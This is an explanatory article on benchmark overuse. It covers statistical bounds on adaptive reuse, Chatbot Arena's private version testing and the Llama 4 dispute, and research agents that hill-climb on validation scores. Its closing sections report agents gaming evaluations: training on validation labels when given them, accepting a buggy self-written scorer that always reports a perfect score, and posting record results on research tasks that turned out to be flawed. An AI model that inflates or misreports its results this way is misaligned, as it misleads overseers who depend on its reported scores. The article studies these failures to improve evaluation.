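All of these models are small and long out of date. The table shows only the largest drops, so they are probably somewhat exaggerated by luck. But the standard error of each difference is only about 2 points, so luck can't explain the biggest ones.

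Choosing among versions is unlikely to produce gaps this large. GSM8k has 1,319 test questions, and picking the best of 1,000 equally good versions whose scores have a correlation of 0.8 would inflate a score near 50% by about 2 points. Contamination could more easily explain the gaps, because the problems were public. A developer might also have trained a model on many problems written in the style of GSM8k, or the new problems might be slightly harder. For Llama 3, most of the drop already appeared in the base model, before its developers trained it to follow instructions. This is consistent with contamination in the original training data, but it doesn't rule out the other causes.

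Contamination is a much weaker explanation for the older results. The networks in the CIFAR-10, ImageNet and MNIST studies were trained mainly on each benchmark's own training set, not on text and images gathered across the internet. Near-copies of test images in a training set could still have raised the old scores a little, although CIFAR-10's makers had searched for and removed such copies. On Kaggle, a leak of the test data would normally have raised public and private scores alike, leaving no gap between them. The best evidence that reuse does little harm therefore comes from classifiers trained on fixed datasets. The GSM1k comparison can't show whether this also holds for language models, because it doesn't separate the effects of reuse from those of contamination.

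### Models make similar mistakes

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why adaptive reuse did much less damage than the theory allows. These explanations matter for newer benchmarks, because a protection that depended on how people built image classifiers in 2015 may not exist when software runs the search and the test set is small.

One explanation is that models resemble each other. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) compared 66 ImageNet models and counted how often two of them were both right or both wrong about an image. If their errors were independent, this would happen for 62% of images on average, but the actual figure was 85%. All 66 models were right about 27.8% of the images, and all were wrong about 4.7%.

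Mania and colleagues proved that a test set can safely evaluate more models when the models are similar. With 50,000 images and a list of models fixed in advance, the standard guarantee covers about 257,000 models if every score must be within 1 point of the true score. Accounting for the measured similarity raises this number about fourfold. If the models also made independent errors on every image outside a shared easy set, the limit would be about 100 million. Real models don't quite meet that assumption. Arora and Zhang (2021), in *Rip van Winkle's Razor*, call it difficult to verify, while Mania and colleagues argue that real models are even more alike than it requires, which would make the test set even safer.

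These multiples change the error very little, because it grows so slowly with the number of models. Agreement of 85% instead of 62% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between errors. This reduces selection bias, the inflation from picking the best of many equally good models, by a little over a third.

Mania and colleagues proved that, under adaptive reuse, the error after $k$ tests can grow like $k^{1/4}/\sqrt{n}$ instead of $\sqrt{k/n}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. This holds if all the models a team might have tried, under any history of scores, fall into few enough groups of similar models. The condition is hard to check because nobody can observe the models a team would have built after different scores.

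Some of the similarity remains when a program designs the models. Mania and colleagues ran an automated search over network designs for CIFAR-10 and compared 20 of the designs it evaluated. Their accuracy averaged 96.8%, and two designs agreed on 97.5% of images, whereas they would have agreed on 93.8% if their errors were independent. This again corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6. But the search could only rearrange a fixed set of network parts. A program that can switch to a different language model, or route each question to one of several models, can produce versions that differ much more.

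Similarity between models also can't make up for a small test set. The guarantee that limits the error in 257,000 models' scores to 1 point on 50,000 images would limit it only to about 10 points on 500 questions.

### Many possible answers

ImageNet's 1,000 categories could also help explain its long life. For a benchmark with $m$ equally likely answers per question, Feldman and colleagues proved that no strategy with $k$ tests can beat guessing by more than the order of

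$$\max\left\{\sqrt{\frac{k \log n}{n m}},\; \frac{k \log n}{n}\right\}$$

The proof assumes the attacker knows nothing about the answers. Real developers start with a good model, which rules out most categories for most images. Feldman and colleagues therefore suggest reading $n$ as the number of questions that are still hard and $m$ as the number of answers still plausible for each.

In their attacks on ImageNet, the protection shrank quickly once the attacker used this knowledge. When the attacker used the starting model only to estimate how likely each category was, the score rose by 0.42 points. Focusing on the 10,000 images about which the model was least confident raised the gain to 1.44 points. Choosing only between the model's top two categories for each of those images raised it to 3 points, the gain from their best attack.

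The number of classes can't be the general explanation, because 40 of the Kaggle competitions used AUC, a score normally used for yes/no predictions, and their results looked much like the rest. Having many classes should also help little in a search over combinations of language models. A coding problem has countless possible answers, but once a team has two candidate programs for each problem, the search only chooses between them. With a few hundred questions, perhaps a hundred of them in dispute, and two choices for each, both $n$ and $m$ are small.

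### Short memories and clear gains

The majority-vote attack gives every past score equal weight, however old. In *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, Zrnic and Hardt (2019) modeled researchers who weight results unequally, treating a researcher's knowledge as a system that each new result updates. In one version, old results lose influence over time, and in another, later results have little effect. They proved error bounds that range from the small one for a fixed list of tests to the large one for unrestricted adaptive reuse, depending on how strong these tendencies are.

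The theorems don't prove that real researchers behave this way. Arora and Zhang object that the hypothesis about memory seems impossible to test and doesn't show how to avoid or recognise overfitting. The hypothesis is also a poor reason to trust an automated search, because a program can store the score of every version it has tried and use the whole record before each new step, so its memory needn't fade.

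Blum and Hardt suggested that developers react only to clear improvements and so behave like the Ladder without meaning to, but their proof concerns only the Ladder itself. Recht and colleagues mention this behavior as a possible reason for their results, but say that their data offer little evidence for it over the alternatives. Allouah and Duchi have since used attacks to show that clear gains can reveal a lot on benchmarks with many criteria.

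One result from the CIFAR-10 study counts against the idea that benchmarks stayed reliable because developers ignored small gains. Cutout, a training method that hides part of each image, raised one strong network's score by only 0.12 points on the old test set, or 12 images out of 10,000. On the new images, it raised the score by about 1.5 points. A developer who waited for clear gains on that network would have ignored Cutout, but the small gain was real in this case, so the benchmark would have stayed reliable even if everyone had acted on it.

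A hill-climbing program that keeps every change with a higher score loses whatever protection this habit gave. Its designers can restore some of that protection by requiring a minimum gain. However, on 500 questions, the difference in score between two versions whose per-question results have a correlation of 0.8 has a standard error of 1.3 points, so a minimum large enough to exclude most noise would also reject many real improvements.

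### Recipes that are short to describe

Arora and Zhang start from the idea behind the bit-counting bound, that a system can depend on the test set only as much as its description does. They count only the bits needed to write down the recipe for training a network, not the bits needed to list a modern network's millions of parameters. They can leave the parameters out because these start from random values, and other researchers can use the published recipe to train a network that performs about as well.

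The length of a recipe depends on what its reader already knows. The reader is an imagined expert who knew everything about the field when the test set was created and has been asleep since, like Rip van Winkle. An instruction to train with momentum of 0.9 is short because that technique was familiar before the 2012 ImageNet test set existed. Batch normalisation was invented later, and researchers may have adopted it partly because it raised ImageNet scores. The recipe therefore has to spell it out, which takes about 100 bits.

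If the recipe takes $B$ bits and the system's error rate on $n$ test questions is $\hat e$, then with probability $1-\delta$ its true error rate is at most the value $e^*$ that solves

$$e^* = \hat e + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 2 \; e^*(1-e^*)\,\bigl(B + \log_2(C/\delta)\bigr)}{n}}$$

where $C$ is the longest recipe allowed, here 5,000 bits. This is stricter than the general bit-counting bound when errors are rare. Arora and Zhang applied it to two ImageNet networks, using top-5 error, which counts an answer as wrong only if the correct category is missing from the model's five best guesses. The ranges in the table come from two ways of counting the bits in English text. The expert may or may not know AlexNet already, since its developers seem to have designed it on an earlier version of the data.

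| | ResNet-152 | DenseNet-264 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the reused images | 4.49% | 5.29% |
| Recipe length if the expert knows AlexNet | 426–556 bits | 362–454 bits |
| Highest plausible true error | 7.39–7.89% | 8.08–8.47% |
| Recipe length if not | 729–1,032 bits | 741–980 bits |
| Highest plausible true error | 8.49–9.49% | 9.55–10.35% |

These guarantees limit the worst case but don't measure the reuse gap. Even under the tightest one, ResNet-152 could make up to 65% more errors on new images than on the old ones. But unlike the usual bounds for adaptive reuse, they hold no matter how many models the whole field had tested on ImageNet. The estimate depends on judgement about what the expert knew and how to count the bits.

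This explanation depends less than the others on who or what runs the search. A program could try a million versions, and the guarantee would still hold if the winning version had a short recipe and the test set were large. The guarantee gives no protection on a small test set. With 500 questions, the general bound allows an error of up to 55 points for a 426-bit recipe.

Recipes for language-model systems may also be much longer. At Arora and Zhang's rate of 10 bits per word, a 300-word prompt counts as 3,000 bits, unless the expert could have written an equally good one without seeing any scores. If the model trained on text published after the benchmark, the expert would need that text too, and it might contain the test answers. Researchers can test directly how far the solutions that AI agents find can be shortened without lowering their scores, and a compression experiment has begun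 to do so.

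## What happens when a company privately tests many versions of a model?

Rankings hardly change when every competitor tunes on the test set to about the same extent. But on Chatbot Arena, a widely cited ranking of language models, some companies tested many more versions than others and published only the scores they chose. This practice led to a dispute, and it is the best-documented case of companies picking the best of many attempts on a public leaderboard.

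### From votes to ratings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where anyone can compare language models for free. A university group called LMSYS launched it in 2023. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes the procedure. A visitor writes a prompt and sees answers from two models, which the site picks and labels only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting that A is better, B is better, they tie or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

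Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that the difference between two models' ratings determines how often each one wins:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_i - R_j)/400}}$$

Here $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the two ratings. Two models with equal ratings each win half the votes, a model with a 14-point lead wins 52%, and a model with a 100-point lead wins 64%. Arena computes the ratings that make the recorded votes most likely. It can compare two models that have never been paired by using their results against shared opponents.

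The difference in Arena ratings between a new version of a model and its predecessor understates how consistently voters prefer one of them. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and found that votes between versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as the ratings predict. Near-copies differ in only a few details, so voters judge them on those details. Correcting the ratings for this effect barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

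The Arena has no fixed list of questions, which gives it some protection against overfitting. Each new version is tested on new prompts by new voters, so luck in earlier scores doesn't carry over, even if those scores influenced the version's design. The majority-vote attack on a fixed test set would fail here because answers inferred from one round would be useless in the next. But a company can still benefit from luck by testing many versions and publishing only the one that scores highest.

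Using new voters for each version also removes a safeguard of fixed benchmarks. When versions of one system are tested on the same 500 questions, they share much of their luck, so choosing the highest score adds less bias. On the Arena, each version gets its own sample of votes, so the errors are nearly independent and almost all of the noise can contribute to that bias.

### Twenty-seven versions before Llama 4

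*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examined about 2 million Arena votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers. Some of the researchers worked with Cohere, a company that competes on the leaderboard, which gave them access to its private Arena data but also a stake in the outcome.

Arena leaves private tests out of the data it releases, so the team looked for them on the site itself. From January to March 2025, it collected 5,864 battles (pairs of answers to the same prompt) and asked the models who they were. Arena discards votes in which a model reveals its identity, so the search did not affect the ratings. For instance, an anonymous model called "kronus" identified itself as Llama, trained by Meta, in 73 answers. Models can be wrong about their own origin, and 14 anonymous models never gave a clear answer, so the counts are approximate.

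On the main leaderboard, the team found 27 private models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and one each from several smaller companies. Meta was preparing to release Llama 4 at the time. It had another 16 on the leaderboard for image tasks. The team found no private models from academic labs.

A developer could privately test several versions, publish only the best one's score and withdraw the rest, which is best-of-N selection. Singh and colleagues simulated this for a family of versions with an average rating of 1200, and the best of 20 versions scored about 50 points higher. In another simulation, a weaker family of models overtook a stronger one because the weaker family's developer picked the best of several versions while the rival submitted only one.

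The researchers also ran a test on the real Arena site in March 2025. They submitted two copies of Aya Vision 8B, a Cohere model that can interpret images, without telling Arena they were identical. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The researchers then compared two different versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B, which had both done well in Cohere's internal tests. These scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

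The 17-point difference in the first result is about what chance would produce. Each score had a 95% interval of roughly 21 points either way, or a standard error of about 11 points. With errors of this size, the scores of two identical models will differ by 12 points on average, and publishing the higher one will overstate the model's true score by about 6 points on average.

The 38-point difference between the two larger models is about 2.2 standard errors, which makes it harder to explain by chance. Voters probably did prefer one version to the other, but the 95% interval runs from about 4 to 72 points, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

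Private tests also give developers data, because developers serve their own models and see the prompts that Arena's visitors send. Going from one private version to three raised Cohere's share of the prompts from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had received 19.2% and 20.4% of all Arena data, while 83 models with downloadable weights had together received 29.7%. Developers can raise their scores by training on these conversations as well as by picking the best version.

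### Arena's reply

The operators, then called LMArena, rejected most of the criticism. *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objects mainly to the simulation, whose result depends on how much the versions' ratings vary. LMArena says the researchers chose that variance arbitrarily. It also disputes a gain of more than 100 points. The first version of *The Leaderboard Illusion* gave about 100 in one place and 50 in another.

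LMArena ran its own simulation, starting from real Arena data. Picking the best of 50 identical versions, each with 3,000 votes, raised the score by about 11 points. LMArena adds that this gain shrinks towards zero after release, as new visitors vote on the chosen model.

Their technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, also objects that the original simulation combines the effect of luck, which new votes will remove, with the effect of choosing among versions that really differ. The note calls helping developers find the best version "part of a benchmark's job".

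The reply also disputes several other points:

- The two identical models had overlapping error intervals, so their scores were consistent with equal ability. (LMArena gives the lower score as 1054 instead of 1052.)
- Every developer may test as many versions as it likes if Arena has the capacity, and large companies test more because they build more. Arena had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI.
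- The testing policy had been public since March 2024, so it was not secret.
- Open models made up 40.9% of the leaderboard. The 8.8% figure in the paper left out models such as Llama and Gemma, whose weights are public but whose licences are restrictive.
- The best models appear more often because this gives visitors a better experience, whichever company made them.
- A reported 112% gain from training on Arena data came from a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a language model, not from votes on the Arena.

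Letting every developer test many versions doesn't fully answer the complaint about fairness. The permission does little for smaller developers who don't know about it or can't afford to build the versions, and Singh and colleagues suspected that only some developers had known about it.

### How much of the gain is luck?

The two sides disagree less than their headline numbers suggest. If two models are evenly matched and every vote picks a winner, the standard error of a rating after $n$ votes is about

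$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{n}} \times \frac{400}{\ln 10} \approx \frac{347}{\sqrt{n}}$$

After 3,000 votes, the standard error of a version's score is 6.3 points. The expected maximum of 50 standard normal draws is 2.25, so the best of 50 identical versions will score about 14 points too high on average. LMArena's simulation gave 11. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues calculated 17.7 for the same case, using the approximation $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, which overestimates the expected maximum for so few versions.

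*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) gives a similar estimate for 27 versions, the number Meta tested. If each version gets 3,464 votes, the median for a model joining the leaderboard, picking the best one raises the score by about 10 points. If a single language model with a single prompt replaced the human voters, the estimate would be 41 points, because more votes from the same judge don't average out its errors.

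Noise alone doesn't explain a gain of 50 points. For the best of 20 versions to score 50 points above the average, the scores must have a standard deviation of about 27 points. Noise after 3,000 votes has a standard deviation of only 6.3 points, so the versions' true ratings would need a standard deviation of about 26. Roughly 47 of the 50 points would then be real. The next table applies the same calculation to 50 versions with 3,000 votes each.

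| Spread of true ratings | Winner's average lead | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| 5 points | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| 10 points | 27 | 19 | 8 |
| 20 points | 47 | 43 | 4 |

LMArena is therefore right that a large gain has to come from real differences between versions, and that the simulation assumed the size of those differences instead of measuring it. But the assumption isn't absurd, since the 38-point difference between the two larger Aya models, taken at face value, implies a spread of about 24 points. That is very weak evidence, because it comes from one pair of versions, which the researchers had picked to bring out a difference. They couldn't estimate how much Meta gained because they had no access to the scores of its private models.

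Luck alone can change a model's rank when scores are close. IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary from a Chinese technology news site, gives the ranking for the first week of September 2026. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 1507 points, and every model in the top ten had at least 1492. The model in 20th place had 1482, so another 14 points would have put it in the top eight. A careful reader would treat many of these models as tied, as IT之家 advises, but a company can still quote its rank when it announces a new model.

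If Arena keeps counting the old votes, new votes only gradually reduce the part of the score that came from luck. Suppose a version won with a score that was 14 points too high after 3,000 private votes. After another 2,000 votes, the combined score is still about 9 points too high on average, and after another 27,000 it is about 1 point too high. If Arena counted only votes cast after the choice, the bias would disappear at once. New votes don't remove the real part of the lead.

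### The version of Llama 4 on the Arena

The value of the real part of the gain depends on why voters prefer the winning version. In early April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 model Maverick rose to second place on the leaderboard. This puzzled people who had tried it, because it seemed no better than models ranked below it. Meta had submitted a different version to the Arena from the one they had used, a variant "optimized for conversationality".

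Luck could explain at most a small part of such a result. Voters apparently did like the conversational version, and more votes on it would have confirmed that. The mistake was to treat its rating as a measure of the model Meta released. New Arena votes would have revealed the problem only if they had been votes on the released model.

Even if a company submits exactly what it releases, it can end up with a version that suits Arena's voters better than the company's other users. Suppose that 50 versions have true ratings with a spread of 10 points, and that half of the variance comes from general competence and half from tone and formatting. If the two are unrelated, the winner's real lead of 19 points will on average be half competence and half tone and formatting, so someone who wants correct tax calculations benefits from only half of it.

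The points a model gains from luck are like a reuse gap on a fixed benchmark, and the points it gains from style are a transfer gap for any user who doesn't share the voters' taste. The style points may not be a gap for a company building a general chatbot, since its customers might like the same tone. In a statement quoted by The Decoder, LMArena called it "a positive thing" if private testing helps models suit millions of people's preferences.

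However, Singh and colleagues note that many of the voters are developers and that Arena didn't accept prompts longer than 12,000 characters. In one sample of 33,000 conversations, dozens of questions were about *Star Trek* and none mentioned Chaucer. Choosing versions by Arena score will therefore favour those that do well on this mix of questions.

### The rules in 2026

Arena has changed some of its rules since the dispute, but the April 30, 2026 policy in its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* still allows every developer to test several anonymous versions of a model before release. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each version unless the developer withdraws it first, then shares the results privately and removes the version from the site.

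With a thousand votes per version, the standard error is about 11 points, so the best of 50 identical versions will score about 25 points too high by luck. If the developer releases a model that it tested this way, Arena marks the model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after the release.

In its 2025 reply, LMArena promised a similar label only for developers who tested more than ten versions at once, and only until 2,000 new votes arrived. The newer rule covers all developers, but it doesn't define "enough" or specify whether the private votes still count afterwards. LMArena also removes the label only after launch, while a company is likely to want its ranking on launch day.

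Arena has a rule against mismatches like the one with Llama 4. A developer that launches a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the Arena and public versions are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena takes the model off the leaderboard until it can test the public version.

The next table compares the main recommendations of Singh and colleagues with the 2026 policy.

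| Recommendation | Arena's policy in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Keep the score of every tested version public | Developers can withdraw unreleased versions, but not public ones once testing starts |
| Set a strict limit on private versions per developer | No fixed number, only the limits of Arena's capacity |
| Disclose how many versions a developer tested | No requirement |
| List retired models publicly | Arena keeps a public list |
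| Choose models for battles to reduce uncertainty in the ratings | Usually equal chances for public models, with more for new and leading ones |

Arena still shares conversations from private tests with the developers to help them improve their models. A company that tests more versions therefore has more scores to choose from and more conversations to learn from. At least one of the two models in every battle must be public, so a company can't have voters compare two of its unreleased versions directly.

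Arena now makes money from developers' interest in testing. In June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Arena's paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue. Strict limits on private testing might now cost Arena money, though the revenue is not evidence that the public ranking is biased.

The omission of the number of versions tested matters most to people outside the company. A rating of 1500 after 3,000 votes is an unbiased estimate if the company tested one version, but it could be 14 points too high if the company picked the best of 50. The published error interval is the same in both cases.

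Anyone with the full list of private scores could correct the winner's score by shrinkage. If 50 scores after 3,000 votes each had a standard deviation of 12 points, about 72% of the winner's lead over the average would be real, so a version that scored 27 points above the average should score about 19 points above it with new voters. Companies could publish such a list without revealing anything about how they built the models.

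## What happens when AI agents do the hill-climbing?

A research agent, an AI system that proposes, runs and scores experiments by itself, can test as many versions of a small model in under an hour as Meta tested on Chatbot Arena's main leaderboard in about three months. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, had agents built on Anthropic's Claude Opus repeat a typical loop:

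1. Read the results so far and decide what to try next.
2. Change the training code.
3. Train a model and get its score on a validation set.
4. Keep the change if the score improved, and otherwise undo it.
5. Start again.

Their instructions require at least 15 rounds and forbid the agent from stopping to ask a person anything. Some other agents keep several promising versions and can build on any of them (tree search) or combine parts of two (evolutionary search).

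The default settings of *MLEvolve* (2026), an agent for machine-learning competitions, allow up to 500 steps in 12 hours, or one every 86 seconds, with three branches of the search running in parallel. When each version takes hours to train, an agent that runs one experiment at a time on one GPU tests only about 1 to 20 versions a day, Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) write in *AIRA2*. Their own agent, developed mainly at Meta, uses eight GPUs to test about eight times as many.

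### The guiding score and the hidden score

Every score can influence the agent's next proposal, so the whole search is adaptive reuse of the validation set. To measure the overfitting, researchers compare the winning version's validation score with its score on a hidden test set not used in the search. If both sets come from the same source and the same code scores them, the difference is a reuse gap. If the agent calculates its own validation score, the difference also reflects any mistakes in the agent's scoring code.

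In *FML-bench*, Zou, Lam and colleagues (2026) measured this gap for six agents on 18 research tasks in areas such as privacy, fairness and continual learning. The agents all used the same language model, and each had three 100-step runs on each task. They saw only validation scores. After the last step, the benchmark's software took the version with the best validation score and tested it once on hidden data.

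The agents raised the test score by 0.13 to 0.19 on average, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the worst and best possible scores. Their validation and test gains differed by 0.025 to 0.045, or about 13% to 30% of the test gain. These figures overstate the overfitting because Zou and colleagues ignored the sign of each difference, so a validation gain smaller than the test gain counts as much as a larger one. Autoresearch, a plain hill-climber, found its best version at step 91 on average, so it was still improving near the end. Its validation and test gains differed by 0.033, in the middle of the range.

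An earlier paper, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2025), found that agents often don't submit their best version. The researchers tested a system called AIRA-dojo on MLE-bench, a collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions. An agent gets a medal if its entry would have won one against the human contestants. Normally the agent submits the version with the best validation score. When the researchers instead picked the version with the best test score, medal rates rose by 9 to 13 percentage points.

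A real contestant could not choose a version by its test score, and the experiment overstates what better selection could achieve, because a version chosen that way is partly lucky on the test set. But some of the difference is probably real, which would mean the agents had built better versions than the ones they submitted.

### Hidden splits and outside scoring

Toledo and colleagues had also seen agents' results get worse in longer searches, and attributed this to overfitting. In March 2026, many of the same researchers tested that explanation with a new agent, AIRA2. They randomly split each competition's labelled data once, using 80% for training, 10% for scoring versions during the search and 10% for choosing the final entry. The agent never sees the labels in the two smaller parts. A separate program scores each version and returns only the result.

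Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 30 MLE-bench competitions, three times each, for up to 72 hours. In a second setup, the agent scored its own work, as earlier systems do, by writing the validation code, choosing the splits and reporting the result. A third setup kept the hidden splits but made every attempt start without knowledge of earlier versions. The table gives the average percentile rank, which is roughly the share of human contestants that the entry would beat. The standard errors are 3.4 to 4.3 points.

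| Setup | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full AIRA2 | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agent scores its own work | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Every attempt starts from scratch | 54.7 | 64.0 | 65.2 |

Hambardzumyan and colleagues report a benefit from their scoring method of 13.0 points after 24 hours and 18.4 after 72, but the averages in the table imply 15.0 and 19.7. With self-scoring, the agent made no progress after the first day.

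AIRA2 ranked about 11 points lower by the end when it started every attempt from scratch, which resembles working through a list of versions fixed in advance. These ranks come from the hidden test sets, so building on earlier results must have produced real improvements.

### Noise, bugs or overfitting?

Hambardzumyan and colleagues conclude that the earlier decline came from inconsistent evaluation, not from agents fitting their validation data. When every version is scored on its own random validation split, chance affects each score separately, as on Chatbot Arena, and selection inflates the winner's score more than it would on a shared split.

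Suppose that an agent tests 500 versions on 500 examples each, and that their true accuracies average 70% with a standard deviation of 1 point. If each version is tested on its own split, the errors are independent, and the highest-scoring version will score 6.9 points above the average version but be only 1.3 points better. If all versions share a split and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the highest-scoring version will score 4.1 points above average and be 2.2 points better.

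This kind of noise makes a search less effective, but in the simple normal model it doesn't make the chosen version worse as the search continues. Bugs in the scoring code can make it worse. In one competition, the task was to predict how visitors to Chatbot Arena would vote. An agent stored the correct answers as text but told the scoring function to expect numbers, and the function returned a perfect error of 0.0 whatever the predictions were. If a search accepts such a score, no later version can beat it.

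Longer searches are more likely to hit a bug like this. If one version in 200 had such a bug, the chance of hitting at least one would be 5% after 10 versions, 39% after 100 and 92% after 500. Results would get worse over time even if no version had fitted the validation data.

Several results support the researchers' explanation. Choosing the final entry by its score on the examples that guided the agent's search, rather than on the unseen 10%, made only a marginal difference. It should have worked much worse if the agent had overfitted those examples. With either method, the final entry was only about 4 percentile points below the version with the best test score. Between 24 and 72 hours, AIRA2's average rank rose in 24 of the 30 competitions, stayed at 100 in four and fell in two. The largest fall, from 95.9 to 93.7 in a tweet-sentiment contest, is well within the variation between runs.

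The timing also fits this explanation. Adaptive overfitting should build up as the agent sees more scores, but the loss from self-scoring was already 16.5 points after three hours, about the same as after 24. Some overfitting could still have happened by then, because three hours on eight GPUs is 24 GPU-hours of computing.

The comparison can't show which part of the new method mattered, because it changes four things at once:

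- Every version faces the same validation examples.
- The agent can't see the labels and so can't train on them.
- The agent doesn't write or run the scoring code.
- The final choice uses examples that didn't guide the search.

The two ways of choosing the final entry gave similar results, which suggests that the last change contributed little. The effects of the other three changes can't be separated. Testing a fixed split with self-reported scores, for example, would have shown how much of the loss came from changing splits. Hambardzumyan and colleagues expect that true overfitting could still become a problem as agents get more compute.

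### Fitting a strategy into 32 tokens

Arora and Zhang had argued that a model can't be badly overfitted if a knowledgeable reader could rebuild it from a short enough recipe. Agents make this idea testable, because a fresh copy of an agent remembers nothing from an earlier run. Bertran and colleagues published such a test in June 2026, using three agents:

1. The explorer searched for a good model, sometimes for several hundred rounds, and saw a validation score for each attempt.
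2. Whenever it set a record, the compressor read its notes and code and condensed the strategy into at most 32 tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
3. The reproducer tried to rebuild the model from this summary and the training data, without seeing the explorer's code or any validation score.

They used eight datasets. Five were for classification and consisted of census incomes, synthetic gene data, film reviews, and CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images. The other three were for generating images, modelling Wikipedia text and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer.

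The reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, for 38 of 41 records. It failed on two ImageNet records and one CIFAR-10 record. Doubling the summary to 64 tokens did not change the number of successes.

For one model of Wikipedia text, the explorer had made about 30 choices that differed from the defaults. Bertran and colleagues shortened its summary step by step and gave each version to five reproducers. The results held up at 16 tokens but became much worse at 8, when the summary no longer specified the batch size and two details of the network's design.

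The 5% criterion is lenient. On the census and film-review data, reproducers with an empty summary averaged 79.2% and 91.1% accuracy on hidden data. The best models that agents found in a companion experiment scored 81.9% and 94.3% on validation data, which is less than 5% better in relative terms. An empty summary would probably have passed the test on both datasets, so the eight successes there are weak evidence of compression. The gene data give much stronger evidence, because an empty summary led to 61.8% accuracy, while the best model reached 74.9%.

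A second difficulty is that the reproducer is a language model trained on years of papers about CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, whereas Arora and Zhang's imagined reader had learned nothing since the test set was created. A few words can therefore prompt the model to use methods that researchers adopted partly because they scored well on those same images. The model might even have memorized some validation examples. Bertran and colleagues argue against memorization because the explorer needed many rounds to improve and very short summaries failed, but they say only newly collected data would settle the question. The reproducers matched all four records on the synthetic gene data, which avoid most of this problem.

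In the main experiments, the explorer's scores on the validation data and on hidden data stayed close together on all eight datasets. The classification tasks had between 5,000 and 50,000 validation examples, so luck could inflate the scores only slightly. Picking the best of 300 equally good models with 94% accuracy on 5,000 examples would add about 1 point if their errors were independent and 0.4 points if the errors had a correlation of 0.8. By contrast, the majority-vote attack could gain about 8 points from 300 submissions on 5,000 yes/no questions. The close match is therefore good evidence that these agents did nothing like the attack, even by accident, but it doesn't show how they would behave with a few hundred examples.

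### One bit per attempt

Bertran and colleagues also limited the explorer's feedback. After each attempt, it received one bit instead of a score, indicating whether the new model had beaten the previous best. This is stricter than the Ladder, a related method that shows a rounded score when it accepts an improvement. They ran each condition three times on each dataset.

On all eight datasets, the explorer did as well or slightly better on hidden data when it received one-bit feedback instead of full scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agent mostly chooses between quite different strategies, whose effects are large enough to detect without exact scores.

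One-bit feedback also permits a useful guarantee. Bertran and colleagues fixed the limits in advance at 50 attempts and seven improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so the seventh can occur in at most $\binom{49}{6}$ patterns, or about 14 million. The agent's earlier feedback therefore amounts to about 24 bits at that point. A union bound over the patterns gives a 95% confidence interval that covers every improvement in a run:

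| Dataset | Validation examples | Final accuracy | Larger side of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes | 50,000 | 81.9% | 1.2 points |
| Film reviews | 20,000 | 94.3% | 1.0 points |
| Gene data | 20,000 | 74.9% | 2.1 points |
| ImageNet | 25,000 | 66.0% | 2.0 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 93.9% | 2.5 points |

Validation and hidden scores differed by 0 to 1.9 points. These intervals are narrow enough to confirm that some of the later models really were better than the early ones, which the usual bounds for adaptive reuse can rarely do.

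The guarantee depends heavily on the number of questions. With 500 questions and the same limits, the simplest form of the bound allows an error of about 15 points after the seventh improvement. The allowed error would also grow if the agent had thousands of attempts.

### When agents can see the validation examples

If overfitted gains depend on quirks of the validation set, they shouldn't be transferable through a short summary. To test this, Bertran and colleagues provoked overfitting. They told the explorer that its only goal was to maximize the validation score and gave it the validation examples with their labels. They also shrank the validation sets for five of the eight tasks, in one case from 5,000 examples to 200, and some of the data contained deliberately wrong labels.

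The agents overfitted on every task by training on the validation examples. Some fine-tuned a finished model on them, while others mixed them into the training data. Of the 102 records the agents set, 38 had a validation result more than 10% better than the hidden one.

Reproducers then tried to rebuild all 102 models from 128-token summaries. Their results fell more than 5% short of the explorer's validation result for all 38 overfitted models and for 6 of the other 64. As a test for serious overfitting, failure to reproduce therefore had no false negatives and a false-positive rate of 9%.

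False alarms would matter more where overfitting is rare. If only 5% of an agent's models were overfitted, a test with these error rates would still catch them all, but almost two-thirds of its alarms would be false. The overfitted models were also easy to detect, because training on the validation examples creates large gaps. An agent that gained 2 points through lucky choices would count as sound under the 10% rule, and the 5% rule probably wouldn't flag it either.

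The stress test is evidence about training on test data, and it doesn't measure how much repeated scoring alone can inflate a result. An agent can also find test data on its own. Hambardzumyan and colleagues ran AIRA2 on 20 research tasks from the AIRS-Bench collection, and it beat the best published result on 11 of them. When they read the code, they found problems in five of the 11.

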